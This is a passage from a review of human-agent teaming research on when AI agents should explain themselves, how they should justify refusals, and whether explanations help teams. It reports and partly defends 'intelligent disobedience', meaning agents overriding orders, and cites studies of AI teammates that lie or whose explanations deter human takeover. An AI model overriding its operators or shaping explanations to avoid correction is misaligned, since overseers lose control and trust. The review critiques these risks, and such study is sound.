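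Interruptions also did unusually little harm in the game. Players had a limited number of turns but could take their time over each one, so they never lost a treasure by reading a justification. Ratings of workload did not differ significantly between the groups. In the kitchen, the soup keeps cooking and other people keep moving while the human reads. The environment displays might do worse there, because players who saw them took 2.9 seconds over a move with a justification, compared with 1.7 seconds in the policy groups.

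Most of the benefit seems to have come from getting players to follow the drones' advice. Those who followed it more often found more treasures (a correlation of 0.77), because the advice was good. Luebbers and colleagues expect that players would have done significantly worse with incompetent drones, since the policy sentences gave them little to question. They therefore recommend policy justifications when the agent is better at the task than the person, and environment justifications when the person is better.

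Greater trust does not explain why players followed the drones more. On a seven-point scale, players who saw policy justifications rated their trust in the system at 4.05, compared with 5.03 for those who saw environment justifications and 4.87 for those who saw none.

### Watching what the partner does

To calculate D and T, the agent needs to know what the person is planning. Luebbers and colleagues assume that the person still believes the last recommendation they received and wants to follow it. This is convenient because the agent already has that recommendation, but it means the agent learns little from the person's behaviour. If a player ignores the drones and explores a different corner, the drones update the player's position but still assume the player wants to follow the old advice. Under the rule, they may then justify a change from a plan the player abandoned several turns ago.

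The robot in *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2020) uses the person's behaviour to decide when to explain. It makes salads with a human partner in a real-time cooking game, and has a plan for both of them, in which it might slice lettuce while the human gets a plate. At each time step, it compares the human's movements with those it would expect under various plans, and updates the probability that the human is following each one. The robot explains when the probability that the human is following its plan drops below a threshold.

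Suppose the human goes to the basket for more lettuce when the robot expected them to get a plate. The robot says what each should be working on and what each should be doing right now. If the human keeps taking lettuce anyway, the robot makes a new plan in which the human gets the plate later. Every explanation also raises the robot's estimate of the chance that the human knows the plan, so the robot is less likely to repeat itself. Gao and colleagues report that the explanations significantly improved both the team's performance and people's opinion of the robot.

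This approach is also limited, because it treats the robot's plan as correct. If the human is taking more lettuce for a good reason that the robot doesn't know about, the robot will explain its own plan instead of asking about theirs. The robot also doesn't work out why the human departed from the plan. They might have a different goal, be pursuing the right goal in the wrong way, or not know that a step has to come first. Gao and colleagues considered these causes too hard to tell apart, so the robot explains several parts of its plan at once, which makes the message longer.

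The two methods would work well together. Gao and colleagues' robot has a threshold for how far the human has strayed from the plan, but it doesn't account separately for the cost of interrupting. Luebbers and colleagues' rule includes that cost but estimates the human's plan poorly. An agent could infer the human's plan from their movements, calculate the gaps from that plan, and speak only if V is greater than C. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

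It is also risky for an agent to raise its estimate of what the human knows after every explanation, because the human may not have been listening. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an experiment that hid an attention test inside an AI's explanation, and 87% of the people who saw it failed. The researchers think they hid the test too well. But the AI had also agreed with everyone's first choice on that question, and they ask whether people read explanations closely only when they hope to learn something new, such as when the AI disagrees with them. If so, an agent that explains itself when the human already agrees uses up their patience and may not inform them.

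### Speaking up or waiting to be asked

An agent could explain only when asked. This avoids unwanted interruptions, but it relies on the human knowing there is something to ask about. Asking also takes effort, especially when the person is busy.

People generally seem to like agents that communicate without being asked. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) cites studies in which people preferred proactive teammates and expected them to respond. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* cites research that found volunteering updates was more likely than other habits, including replying immediately, to make people see an AI as an effective teammate. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* describes a study in which 89 patients filled in health history forms. They finished 18% faster and described their symptoms more accurately when explanations appeared automatically than when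 they had to press a help button.

But a form is an easy case because everyone answers the same questions in the same order, so the designers can work out in advance where people will need help, and the patient has nothing else to do at the time. Programming is more like the kitchen example because the person is busy with their own work. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* describes a programming assistant that decided when to interject based on the state of the editor. It made people more productive than an assistant that waited for them, but they preferred it only when its interjections were limited and spaced out.

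What people prefer may also differ from what helps the team. In one experiment, teams improved more when the AI did not volunteer information, because the human and the AI collaborated more. Volunteering information was useful at the beginning, before the two had found a way of working together. This suggests a kitchen agent should say more in its first few rounds with a new partner than in later rounds.

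Whether people can see the problem for themselves also matters. *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) varied how much a robot explained when something went wrong. Fuller explanations improved people's performance when the robot failed to place an object, perhaps because the solution was hard to find without them. When people understood the failure and how to fix it from the start, the amount of explanation made no difference. Extra information that identified neither a cause nor a solution could make performance worse. If the agent drops an onion in front of the human, it doesn't need to say so, but it should mention a pot that has silently stopped heating.

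Waiting to be asked also has risks. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) warns that people may ask for so much clarification that they lose track of the task. It also warns that people who get explanations they didn't want may stop reading them and rely on the system blindly.

A constant display can take up people's attention even though they don't have to ask for explanations or be interrupted by them. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) used triggered messages after a continuous display overwhelmed people in pilot tests. It is probably better for the agent to interrupt when the human is likely to make a serious mistake and can't see it coming, and to answer questions about everything else.

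### Explaining before the task

A partner can learn much of what they need to know before the task starts. Suppose the two cooks agree before the round that whoever takes a plate will serve, and the other will fill the next pot. When the human takes the plate and the agent turns towards the onions, the human already knows why it turned and what it will do next. The agent has to speak only if it departs from the agreement, and it can be brief because they both know the original plan.

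Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues write in *Timing Matters* that earlier research found that explanations given before an action improve trust and understanding, but that the best timing is still unclear, especially when people's workload varies. Pandya and colleagues gave one such explanation by showing people landmarks before the maze task, and it worked, at least for the first game.

Explaining in advance is limited because the agent has to guess what will come up. Before the round, it can tell the human about the broken pot, but not about one that breaks halfway through.

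An agent can reduce the guesswork by waiting until just before the explanation matters. Tabrez describes a robot arm that played a colour-based version of sudoku with a person and explained mistakes the person was about to make. Irreversible mistakes fell to 20%, compared with 80% without the explanations. The setting helps explain why the effect was so large. The robot could recognise a bad move before the person made it, and the person couldn't undo it afterwards, so both p and g were high.

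The same approach works for the agent's own failures. LeMasurier, Crandall and Yanco (2024) list the assumptions a robot's task depends on and have the robot keep checking them. It can then explain a problem as soon as an assumption proves false, before a step fails. In the kitchen, the agent could check that both pots are heating and report a broken one while the human is still deciding where to take the onion.

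### Explaining after the task

People have more attention to spare after a task than during it. Barber, who works on defences against small drones, gives guidelines for spreading information about an autonomous system over the time before, during and after a task, because operators have too little capacity during it to learn and remember how the system works. An explanation given afterwards can't fix that round, but it can prevent the same misunderstanding in the next one, and there is time for a full counterfactual test.

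Human teams already review their work afterwards. Soldiers use after-action reviews to go over recordings of a mission and work out whether an error was one of perception, decision or execution. Medical teams hold similar debriefings after simulated emergencies. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples, with 2,136 people, and found that debriefings improved effectiveness by about 25% on average.

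In *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*, Gu, Siu and colleagues (2024) adapted the practice for teams of people and AI agents. Their teams have 15 minutes to build a house in the video game *Minecraft*. One of their agents can gather materials but can't place blocks, so the human has to do the building. The agent works through five phases, moving to the next when the house reaches a certain percentage of completion.

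After the game, the human sees two videos side by side, one from their own point of view and one from the agent's. Markers on the timeline show where the agent made a decision, so the human can jump to the moments when its behaviour changed. The human can also ask questions in a chat window next to the videos, which is connected to GPT-4. The model answers from a log of what happened in the game and a document describing how the agent makes decisions. It can't see the videos, but it receives the time at which the human stopped the video, so it can interpret a question about "now".

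In Gu and colleagues' example, the human notices the agent chopping wood when the human already has enough for the whole house, and asks which phase the agent was in. The answer might be that it was still in an early phase because the house wasn't far enough along. The human would then know that placing some blocks would stop the agent from chopping, which is useful in the next game and would have been hard to work out from watching.

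Gu and colleagues had not yet tested whether the tool helps. They planned an experiment in which people would play three games and either use the tool after each one or not. They also suggested making the agent's perception, decisions or actions unreliable at random, to see whether people could tell which had gone wrong. The 25% figure for human teams is encouraging, but it may not carry over to this tool, because human team members can describe what they were thinking and correct each other, while the chat window has only the log and the document. Gu and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a language model explained a robot's logs clearly but not always accurately.

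The agent could also learn from a review. Gu and colleagues propose using the transcript of the conversation to improve the agent's policy, and the same transcript could help set the cost of interrupting, C. If the human says that the warning about the pot was useful but the message about the plates came while they were carrying hot soup, the agent can raise C for similar moments.

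## What should an agent say when it does not do what its partner asked?

An agent that doesn't do what its partner asked should say so at once, give the real reason, and explain what would lead it to comply. Suppose the human tells the kitchen agent to serve the soup, and it stays where it is. Whether the human should wait, repeat the order, insist, or serve the soup themselves depends on why the agent isn't moving.

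| Why the agent isn't complying | What it might say | What the human can do |
|---|---|---|
| It can't | "I can't get to the soup. The trolley is in my way." | Move the trolley or serve the soup |
| Complying would defeat the shared goal | "The soup needs five more time steps. Nobody will accept it now." | Wait, or mention something the agent doesn't know |
| Complying would break a rule | "I can't leave the crate there. It would block the fire door." | Choose another spot, or ask someone who can make an exception |
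| It has misunderstood | "I thought you meant the soup in the other pot." | Rephrase the order |

If the agent says only "I can't" in all four cases, the human may look for an obstacle when the problem is the fire door.

### When the agent can't comply or has misunderstood

A teammate who turns down a task may lack the skill, think someone else would do it better, or already have too much to do. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave* (Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2022) tested whether giving the reason helps. People worked with two software agents in two simulations, one of ship repairs and one of an urban rescue. Team members could ask each other to take over tasks, and the agents declined if, for example, a task was too far away or they were too busy. Each person did one simulation with agents that explained their requests and replies, and the other with agents that didn't.

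Afterwards, the participants predicted how the agents would behave in new situations. The 36 people whose data the researchers analysed averaged 0.74 out of 1 after working with agents that explained themselves and 0.59 after working with agents that didn't. With explanations, they also mentioned an agent's workload about twice as often when describing why tasks change hands. But the explanations didn't make them better at picking the right agent for a job or improve the team's performance. The explanations seem to have mostly helped people know when a request would succeed. The agents explained their own requests as well as their refusals, so some of the benefit may have come from explaining the requests.

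Misunderstandings are harder because the agent doesn't know that it is disobeying. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, points out that even a machine with no autonomy can look rebellious if it misinterprets an instruction. Here too, the kitchen agent can state its interpretation as it acts, as in "Serving the soup in the left pot". Once the human objects, the agent should explain what caused the mistake. "I couldn't see where you were pointing" is more useful than "Sorry, I misunderstood" because it lets the human know to name the pot next time. *Utilising Explanations to Mitigate Robot Conversational Failures* (2023) suggests that a robot can also show such a failure through its behaviour. For example, the kitchen agent could look from one pot to the other.

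### Intelligent disobedience

Sometimes the agent understands the order and could carry it out, but doing so would hurt the team. *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction* (Briggs and Wasylyshyn, 2025) describes a common case, in which the agent believes the person wouldn't have given the order if they knew what it knows. The justification then has to include the missing fact, such as that the soup needs five more time steps. This is model reconciliation again, except that the agent is correcting the reason for an order instead of defending its own plan.

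If only points are at stake, the agent should probably ask "Serve it anyway?" and do as the human says. The human may know something the agent doesn't, for instance that the round is about to end. If someone could get hurt, there is a better case for refusing.

Most cooperative AI systems follow instructions as closely as they can, and Mirsky thinks this limits what they can contribute. Mirsky argues for designing agents capable of *intelligent disobedience*, which means they can judge when not to follow an instruction. Guide dogs already do this. If a blind handler tells the dog to go forward and a car is coming, the dog stays put.

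Mirsky also wants agents to consider the plan that an order belongs to. A guide robot might be able to take the next turn safely, but recognise that the route leads to a crossing its handler can't use safely. Mirsky describes five steps for such a decision, from earlier work with Peter Stone. If the handler is on the way to a station, they might look like this:

1. Global objective: the robot has a standing goal of keeping the handler safe.
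2. Local objective: the handler wants to turn left.
3. Plan recognition: the handler is probably going to the station along the main road.
4. Consistency check: the main road has a dangerous crossing, so the plan conflicts with the standing goal.
5. Mediation: the robot suggests another route, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the order.

A good justification would reveal steps 3 and 4, because that is where the robot is most likely to be wrong. It could say, "I think you're taking the main road to the station, but the crossing there has no signal. Shall we take the next street?" The handler might reply that they are meeting a friend before the crossing. They have time for this conversation because the robot spoke before they reached the kerb, where it could only have refused to move.

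Mirsky proposes three conditions for developing such agents. The agent and the people must share a mission, the limits on what the agent may do on its own must be clear, and humans must keep ultimate control.

The last condition is weaker than it sounds, because Mirsky gives ultimate control to the designers. They decide in advance when a surgical robot may act by itself in an emergency, but the surgeon in the room may have no way to overrule it. At the lowest level of autonomy that allows disobedience, Mirsky intends the user to have the final say on corrections, but the example is a grammar checker that changes a legal document after the user has dismissed its suggestion. A lawyer may have had a good reason for the odd wording. It would be safer if the person working with the agent could also overrule it, at least when nobody else would be in danger, and if the agent explained how to do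 so whenever it refused a request.

Requiring a shared mission also excludes the hardest cases. An agent whose goals differ slightly from its partner's will sometimes disobey when it shouldn't, and its justification may sound just as reasonable as when it is right to disobey. Mirsky accepts this limit for now and suggests starting with fully cooperative settings, such as guide robots, before moving to areas like law enforcement. Mirsky also warns that people could exploit an agent's ability to disobey by getting it to override its safeguards, so the safeguards would need a second layer of protection.

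### Refusing because of a rule

An agent that refuses because of a rule needs a different justification, because new facts about the goal may not change its answer. The human may be right that leaving the crate by the fire door would save time, but the agent should still refuse. *Why and How Robots Should Say No* (Briggs, Scheutz and others, 2022) argues that robots must be able to reject orders that violate norms and could harm people, and that the phrasing of the refusal matters.

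A refusal should state both the rule and the fact that makes it apply. If the agent says only "That would break safety regulations," the human doesn't know which regulation it means and may choose another spot that breaks it too. If the agent says "That would block the fire door," the human can check whether it really is a fire door and keep the area clear if it is. If it isn't, the agent should do what they asked.

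Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, add that the rule must have played a part in the robot's decision, or the justification isn't faithful. An agent that had learned only to avoid the red paint on the floor by fire doors could correctly cite the fire regulations, then block a fire door that had no paint in front of it. They propose an architecture in which norms determine what the robot does, and the robot can describe those norms when it justifies itself.

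Briggs and Wasylyshyn tested how people judge a robot that refuses an instruction because of a rule. They asked 55 people from two US naval research centres to read about two warehouse robots and then rate both. Both robots put a pallet in an empty area when told to. A worker then told each robot to put a pallet in front of an emergency exit. One said "Okay" and did it. The other refused, "because I would be violating safety regulations by blocking an emergency exit".

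| Rating | Robot that obeyed | Robot that refused |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in its performance (0–5) | 3.62 | 4.27 |
| Trust in its morals (0–5) | 3.46 | 4.26 |
| Willingness to rely on it (1–7) | 2.86 | 4.38 |
| "Trustworthy" (0–5) | 2.84 | 3.75 |

People rated the refusal more favorably than obedience on every scale, although they considered the robot that refused slightly less predictable. They wanted a way to monitor its decisions about as much as they did for the obedient robot.

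These results can't show how much the justification helped, because every robot that refused also gave one. On one of the scales, the robot that refused had its largest advantage on the item "Provides appropriate information", so the explanation may account for much of the difference. A robot that obeyed but warned about the exit might also have scored well.

The story also made it clear that the robot was right. Briggs and Wasylyshyn acknowledge that they didn't test robots that refuse harmless orders or overlook real hazards, and that people might trust a robot that makes such mistakes less than one that always obeys. Their follow-up, *Beyond Justification* (2026), suggests that refusals may seem more trustworthy if they also include "constructive elaborations", which would presumably include an offer to put the pallet on the other side of the stack.

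### Explaining disobedience, errors and lies

*I know this looks bad, but I can explain* (Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations for different kinds of bad behaviour. The researchers recruited 156 people online to respond to written scenarios about a teammate, who was human in some and an AI in others. They measured how much people trusted the teammate and how effective they thought the team was.

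Trust in an AI teammate rose when it explained why it had disobeyed an order, but fell when it explained why it had lied to its human teammates. People's gender and ethical outlook also affected how they saw the AI, though the effects varied with the scenario.

Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that the effect of an explanation depends on what the agent did. That seems right but may be incomplete, because the explanation also reveals the agent's priorities. An agent that says it disobeyed to keep someone safe shows that it cares about the right thing, whereas one that explains a lie confirms that it meant to mislead people. It also asks them to believe its explanation just after they have learned that it lies.

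In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) provide a way to check this by keeping the event the same and changing only the reason for it. They had 44 students walk through two simulated military missions behind a partner that could detect explosives. Half the students had a robot partner and half had a human one. In each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone. In one mission, the partner said its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route, knowing the route was dangerous, because they were losing time.

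Students rated the partner from 1 to 5 before the explosion, after it, and after the explanation:

| | Before → after explosion → after "My sensor was too weak" | Before → after explosion → after "I chose the quickest route" |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 4.0 → 2.4 → 3.0 | 4.2 → 2.4 → 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 3.8 → 3.1 → 3.8 | 4.0 → 3.2 → 2.7 |
| Integrity | 3.9 → 3.0 → 3.8 | 4.1 → 3.1 → 3.2 |

The partner did the same thing in both missions, but one explanation restored its reputation for benevolence and the other damaged it further. This supports the idea that people respond to the priorities an explanation reveals. If so, explaining disobedience won't always help, and an explanation such as "I ignored your order because it would have slowed me down" could easily reduce trust.

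Every condition in the study included an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from walking on safely for a while. That might be why ability ratings rose by similar amounts in both missions, but it can't account for the difference in benevolence ratings. Kox and colleagues found no significant difference between human and robot partners, but both were characters on a screen that the student couldn't talk to.

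Neither study shows that an agent should choose whichever explanation produces the most trust. An agent trained to do that would learn to describe its choices as sensor errors and to keep quiet about its lies. The aim is calibrated trust, so the drop in trust after an agent honestly explains a lie may be what the team needs. A partner who knows that the agent sometimes gives false reports can start checking its reports.

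Scenario surveys such as Zhang and colleagues' also leave out much of what makes disobedience difficult. Respondents lose nothing when the agent refuses, and they aren't in a hurry. The scenario tells them what happened, whereas a real partner may have only the agent's account. And someone who reports more trust on a questionnaire may still take the agent off the job. A better test would have people work with an agent over many rounds, with some of its refusals being wrong, and record which refusals they overrule.

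### When the agent is too good at arguing

Such a test would also show whether justifications stop people from overruling an agent when they should. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on research by Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals. The research found that AI systems that explain their recommendations may lead people to worse decisions than systems that only make recommendations. The evaluators weren't giving the AI orders. The risk is probably greater when people do, because they have already decided what should happen, and a justification for refusing is an attempt to change that decision.

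Suppose the human in the kitchen says "Stop, that pot is dirty", and the agent replies that using it will get the soup out eight steps sooner. The reply is true and sounds convincing, but it doesn't address the dirt, and a busy human may accept it anyway. Always giving in when the human disagrees would also be a fault, because the agent's own objection is sometimes sound.

It helps if the justification gives the human something to check, unlike the route comparisons that players readily followed in Luebbers and colleagues' study. The human can check "The soup has five steps left" against the timer, but has to take the agent's word for "Serving now would hurt our score." The agent can keep the justification short and give details when the human asks. Mirsky cites a study by Vered and colleagues in which people trusted an agent more and performed better when they could request information than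 when they got it in a fixed sequence.

It also matters whether the human is telling the agent to do something or to stop. If the agent refuses to start, things usually stay as they are while the two discuss it. If it keeps going while it argues, it may do harm before they finish, so an agent told to stop should normally stop first and explain afterwards. An exception is an agent driving a car in the middle of a motorway, which should respond to "stop" by handing over control or pulling over.

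### When the human takes over

In many settings the human doesn't have to persuade the agent at all, because they can take the controls. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, model this situation. The "terminator" is a person who watches an agent and can interrupt it at any step. They then act in its place for a fixed number of steps, *h*, and each takeover costs the team an amount *c*. The person should take over if

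expected reward if they take over now − expected reward if the agent continues > *c*,

where neither reward includes the cost of the takeover.

Suppose a self-driving car drives well in three lanes of a motorway and badly in the left one. If taking over loses the person 3 points but gains them 10 in the left lane and 1 in any other, they should take over only in the left lane. Someone who doesn't know about the fault can't work this out, and may take over so often that the car is useless or put themselves in danger by never taking over.

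An agent rarely has time to explain each decision as it happens, so Menkes and colleagues show people short clips of its behaviour beforehand. They tested one way of choosing the clips for an agent that drives a car. They train a small program on a set of five clips to predict the car's actions, then measure how much probability the program gives to the car's real actions in situations that weren't in the clips. They search for the set that yields the highest probability.

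They tested this with 160 people and a simulated car that had this kind of fault. In the left lane, the car only accelerated or only braked. Participants watched either five high-scoring clips or five low-scoring ones. They then saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over from the car. Those who had seen the high-scoring clips were significantly better at spotting the left-lane problem (p = 0.02).

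The method gives clips a high score if they help someone predict the agent, including its mistakes. It isn't designed to reassure people, and this is its main protection against discouraging them from taking over when they need to. But the score is an average over all situations, so a rare and dangerous mistake has little effect on it.

Some invented numbers show how this could go wrong. Suppose one clip shows harmless lane changes, which affect 10% of situations. It raises the probability the program gives to the car's real action there from 0.5 to 0.8. Another clip shows a failure to brake, which affects 0.5% of situations, and raises the probability there from 0.1 to 0.9. Menkes and colleagues' score uses logarithms, so the gains are

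0.10 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5) = 0.047 for the lane changes, and

0.005 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 0.011 for the failure to brake.

The method would choose the lane changes, and the person would never see the failure that might kill them. Menkes and colleagues recognise part of the problem and note that odd behaviour on an empty road is common but irrelevant to a takeover. An obvious remedy is to weight each situation by how much the team would lose if the person failed to intervene.

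Showing failures might also make people take over too often. In a pilot study, people who saw a collision in the clips tended to associate the agent with collisions, whatever its speed or lane-changing habits. A designer therefore has to count needless and missed takeovers separately. If the designer only tries to reduce the total number of takeovers, the explanation that scores best will be one that persuades people never to take over. The 160-person study couldn't separate the two mistakes. Participants had to take over in exactly one scene of each pair, so clips that made them more reluctant to intervene in general would not have changed their scores.

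Once the human has taken over the driving, the agent should tell them what they need to know for the next few seconds, such as "There's a cyclist on your right", and save any defence of its own driving for later. It should also find out why they took over before it learns anything from the event, since a driver may have taken the wheel only to leave at the next exit and not because the car drove badly.

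## Do explanations make teams perform better?

Explanations have made some teams perform better, but in most experiments where a person and an agent act together, they changed what people knew or felt about the agent without clearly changing the team's performance. Several of these experiments were small, so "no significant difference" often means that the researchers couldn't tell whether explanations helped. The experiments also used different comparisons. In some, the comparison group's agent was silent, and in others it reported everything it did but not why.

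### Adding reasons to reports

*Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* (Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) describes an early test in which a person and an agent had to find six coloured blocks hidden in a set of rooms and deliver them in a given order. The players couldn't see each other, and could see the blocks in a room only from inside it. Without messages, they might search the same room twice or fetch the same block.

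The agent acted on its partner's messages. It skipped any room the human said they would search, and when the human said they were delivering a block, it moved on to the next block in the sequence. It always reported what it saw and did. In one of the two games each person played, it also stated its goal, as in "I am going to Room B3 to search for an orange block".

The 16 participants took about as long when the agent included its goals (596 seconds on average) as when it left them out (593 seconds). They felt better informed with the goals, rating their understanding of what the agent was doing at 6.1 out of 7, compared with 5.1 without them. When the agent included its goals, 15 of the 16 thought it gave the right amount of information. When it left them out, 10 thought it said too little.

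Harbers and colleagues suggest several reasons why the teams were no faster. Reading the longer messages may have taken as much time as better coordination saved. Many players correctly assumed from the start that the agent would cooperate, so they had no wrong belief to correct. In most situations they could also work out the agent's goal from its action. Someone who knows that the team needs an orange block and that the agent is going to an unsearched room hardly needs to be told that it is looking for an orange block.

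With 16 people, the experiment could also easily have missed a real saving of a minute, because completion times varied by roughly 100 seconds from person to person. They varied partly because some players confused yellow with light green and partly because finding a block took luck.

### Novices and experts in *Minecraft*

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations helped slower players and hindered faster ones. Thirty people each built an 89-piece house in *Minecraft* three times with an agent that could gather and craft materials but couldn't build. In one round, there was no explanation. In another, the screen showed a short phrase stating the agent's current decision, which is a status explanation. In the third, it showed the agent's decision tree, a chart of questions that leads to an action, with the current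 path highlighted. People could always see the game from the agent's viewpoint, so they had some idea of what it was doing even without an explanation.

Everyone had first built the house alone, and their times fell into two clusters. Paleja and colleagues called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices. The novices finished significantly sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the decision tree didn't speed them up. The experts took significantly longer with explanations than without them.

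For half the participants, the display also showed what the agent thought the human was doing. Experts who saw this were significantly slower than experts who saw only how the agent chose its own actions. This is surprising if the agent's guess about its partner is the hardest thing for the partner to work out by watching. The slowdown may have occurred because the display was always on screen, and a correct guess tells people only what they already know about themselves.

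In a separate experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions about it every two minutes. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand the agent's decisions, and the tree also helped them predict what it would do next. But the tree did not help the novices who had to build at the same time. Tests on onlookers, such as the one by Boggess and colleagues, may therefore overstate how much an explanation helps a teammate.

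The difference between novices and experts is plausible, but it rests on a split that Paleja and colleagues found in their data, and one of the two groups had only 13 people. Even the novices had played *Minecraft* for at least 20 hours. The agent also followed hand-written rules, so the results may not carry over to agents with learned policies.

### A kitchen agent that announces its sub-tasks

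*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested explanations from a learned policy in Overcooked-AI. The agent has a manager that chooses one of twelve sub-tasks, such as picking up an onion, and a worker that carries it out step by step. The manager's choice determines what the worker does, so a message that reports this choice is faithful.

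Four triggers decided when the agent spoke:

| Trigger | When it applies | What the agent might say |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The human is in the agent's way, or nearly | "Excuse me, I want to serve the soup" |
| Critical path | The sub-task is essential to progress, such as adding the last onion | "I'll put the onion in the pot" |
| Distance | The agent has walked a set distance since its last message | "I'm going to pick up a dish" |
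| Sub-task change | The manager has switched to a new sub-task | "Now I'll pick up an onion" |

At least six seconds had to pass between messages, so a player could get about 13 messages in an 80-second round. Only the blocking trigger directly involved the human, and it depended on where they stood, not on what they were trying to do.

The 38 participants each played four rounds in the "Counter Circuit" kitchen. The agent was silent for 14 participants, showed messages in a bar at the bottom of the screen for another 14, and spoke its messages aloud for the other 10.

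| | Silent | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Improvement per round | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Bond with the agent (1–7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

The two groups with explanations together averaged 114 points per round, about half a soup less than the group with the silent agent (a soup earns 20 points). They improved faster, by 9.3 points per round compared with 4.6. Neither difference was significant (p = 0.136 for the average and p = 0.087 for the improvement).

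The study had low statistical power, so it could easily miss a real effect. Fernandes and Sardinha calculate that it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in scores only if the difference was at least 0.86 standard deviations, which is about 18 points, or almost a whole soup per round. A 95% confidence interval calculated from their averages runs from a loss of 25 points to a gain of 4. The messages may have made no difference or done considerable harm, but a large benefit is unlikely, at least for people like these participants, who rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10.

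Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that the explanations may have helped people adapt to the agent. Straight lines fitted to the average scores rise from about 118 points in the first round to 132 in the last for the group with a silent agent, and from about 100 to 128 for the groups with explanations. Players with explanations may have improved faster only because the messages distracted them at first, so they started from a lower score.

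The only clear result was that people who heard the agent speak rated their bond with it significantly lower than either of the other groups did. The difference remained significant after a correction for testing 13 scales. Overload is an unlikely cause, because these people didn't find the game more mentally demanding than the people who read the messages did.

The researchers' explanation is that the agent announced intentions that its policy then dropped. The manager chose a sub-task at every time step, ten times a second, so the agent could say "Now I'll pick up an onion" and have a different sub-task a moment later. A person who hears a teammate say this treats it as a commitment. One participant noticed that in the last two rounds the agent often announced one task and then did another. The messages were faithful to the agent's choice when it sent them, but they were a poor guide to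 what it would do next because that choice was unstable.

The agent also had no model of the human and treated the player's position as part of the layout. One participant wanted it to notice people's mistakes and say "Get out the way" instead of announcing that it was trying to serve a plate. Another complained that the agent could only guess what they wanted and that they couldn't tell it to do something else.

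This account is plausible but untested, because all three groups had the same agent. Text may have done less harm only because people missed it, and several in that group said they hadn't noticed the messages until the later rounds. The spoken messages used whatever voice the player's browser supplied, and a poor voice that interrupts every few seconds could be unpleasant even if the agent did what it said it would. The researchers could test these explanations by using the same voice with a manager that keeps each sub-task for several seconds. They recommend building such a manager, along with a model of the human.

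### Showing the agent's next moves

A display can predict what the agent is about to do instead of reporting what it currently intends. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, trained a separate program to predict an Overcooked agent's next three moves and drew them as arrows and icons in the kitchen. The program learned from recordings of the agent playing with other agents. It never used the agent's internal workings, so it can work with a policy that has no sub-tasks to report.

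Eighty-seven people each played one game with each of two agents in five kitchens. One agent had trained only with copies of itself and took little account of its partner. The other had trained with a varied group of partners and was more cooperative. Some participants saw the predictions, some saw random ones, and some saw none.

The predictions raised scores significantly in four of the five kitchens, with both agents. Random predictions didn't help, so the benefit must have come from the information and not from the arrows themselves. In the fifth kitchen, one player can fill the pots while the other serves, and their paths hardly cross. Most teams found this division of work on their own, so there was nothing for the predictions to improve. The predictions were most useful when the agent had several sensible options. For instance, on its way to serve a soup, the cooperative agent might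 take the upper route to avoid the human, while the other agent might take the lower route even though the human was standing in it.

Wang and colleagues ran the game at five steps a second, so the arrows covered little more than half a second. That is too short to convey a plan but gives a partner time to step aside. With human partners, between 60% and 87% of the predicted moves were correct, depending on the kitchen and the agent. A forecast this short has less time to go wrong than an announcement that the agent will fetch an onion, which can take several seconds.

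People who saw the predictions also felt better able to predict the agent's intentions. However, the statistical tests on these ratings treat one person's games in four kitchens as if four different people had played them, which makes the result look more certain than it is. A bigger limitation is that the arrows give no reasons, so the experiment is good evidence for telling people what an agent will do next but can't show whether telling them why would add anything.

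### Partners who depend on each other more

Reasons might matter more when partners depend on each other more. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, includes an experiment on this that Verhagen and colleagues first published in 2022. Seventy-two people each completed two simulated rescue missions with a robot. In one mission, the human and the robot each had four victims to rescue. In the other, they shared all eight, and the robot couldn't carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from girls, so it sometimes needed the human's help.

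Each person worked with one of four versions of the robot. The silent version spoke only to ask for help. The transparent version also said what it was doing, and the explainable version said both what it was doing and why. The adaptive version usually gave each reason only once, and in the last five minutes it gave only the most important messages. Some reasons referred to the partner. For example, the robot could say it had found a victim in a room because the human had told it to look there.

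Verhagen paused each mission twice to ask questions about the robot, such as which rooms it had searched.

| Robot | Correct answers, work divided | Correct answers, work shared |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% |
| Explainable | 47% | 71% |

Verhagen reports no significant effect of the robot's communication on team performance, which combined speed, the number of victims rescued, and whether the team rescued them in the right order. But all three robots that communicated left people significantly better informed than the silent one when the work was divided, and the explainable robot alone did so when it was shared. People also let the explainable and adaptive robots rescue more of the victims that they had found themselves, which suggests that reasons helped them divide the work.

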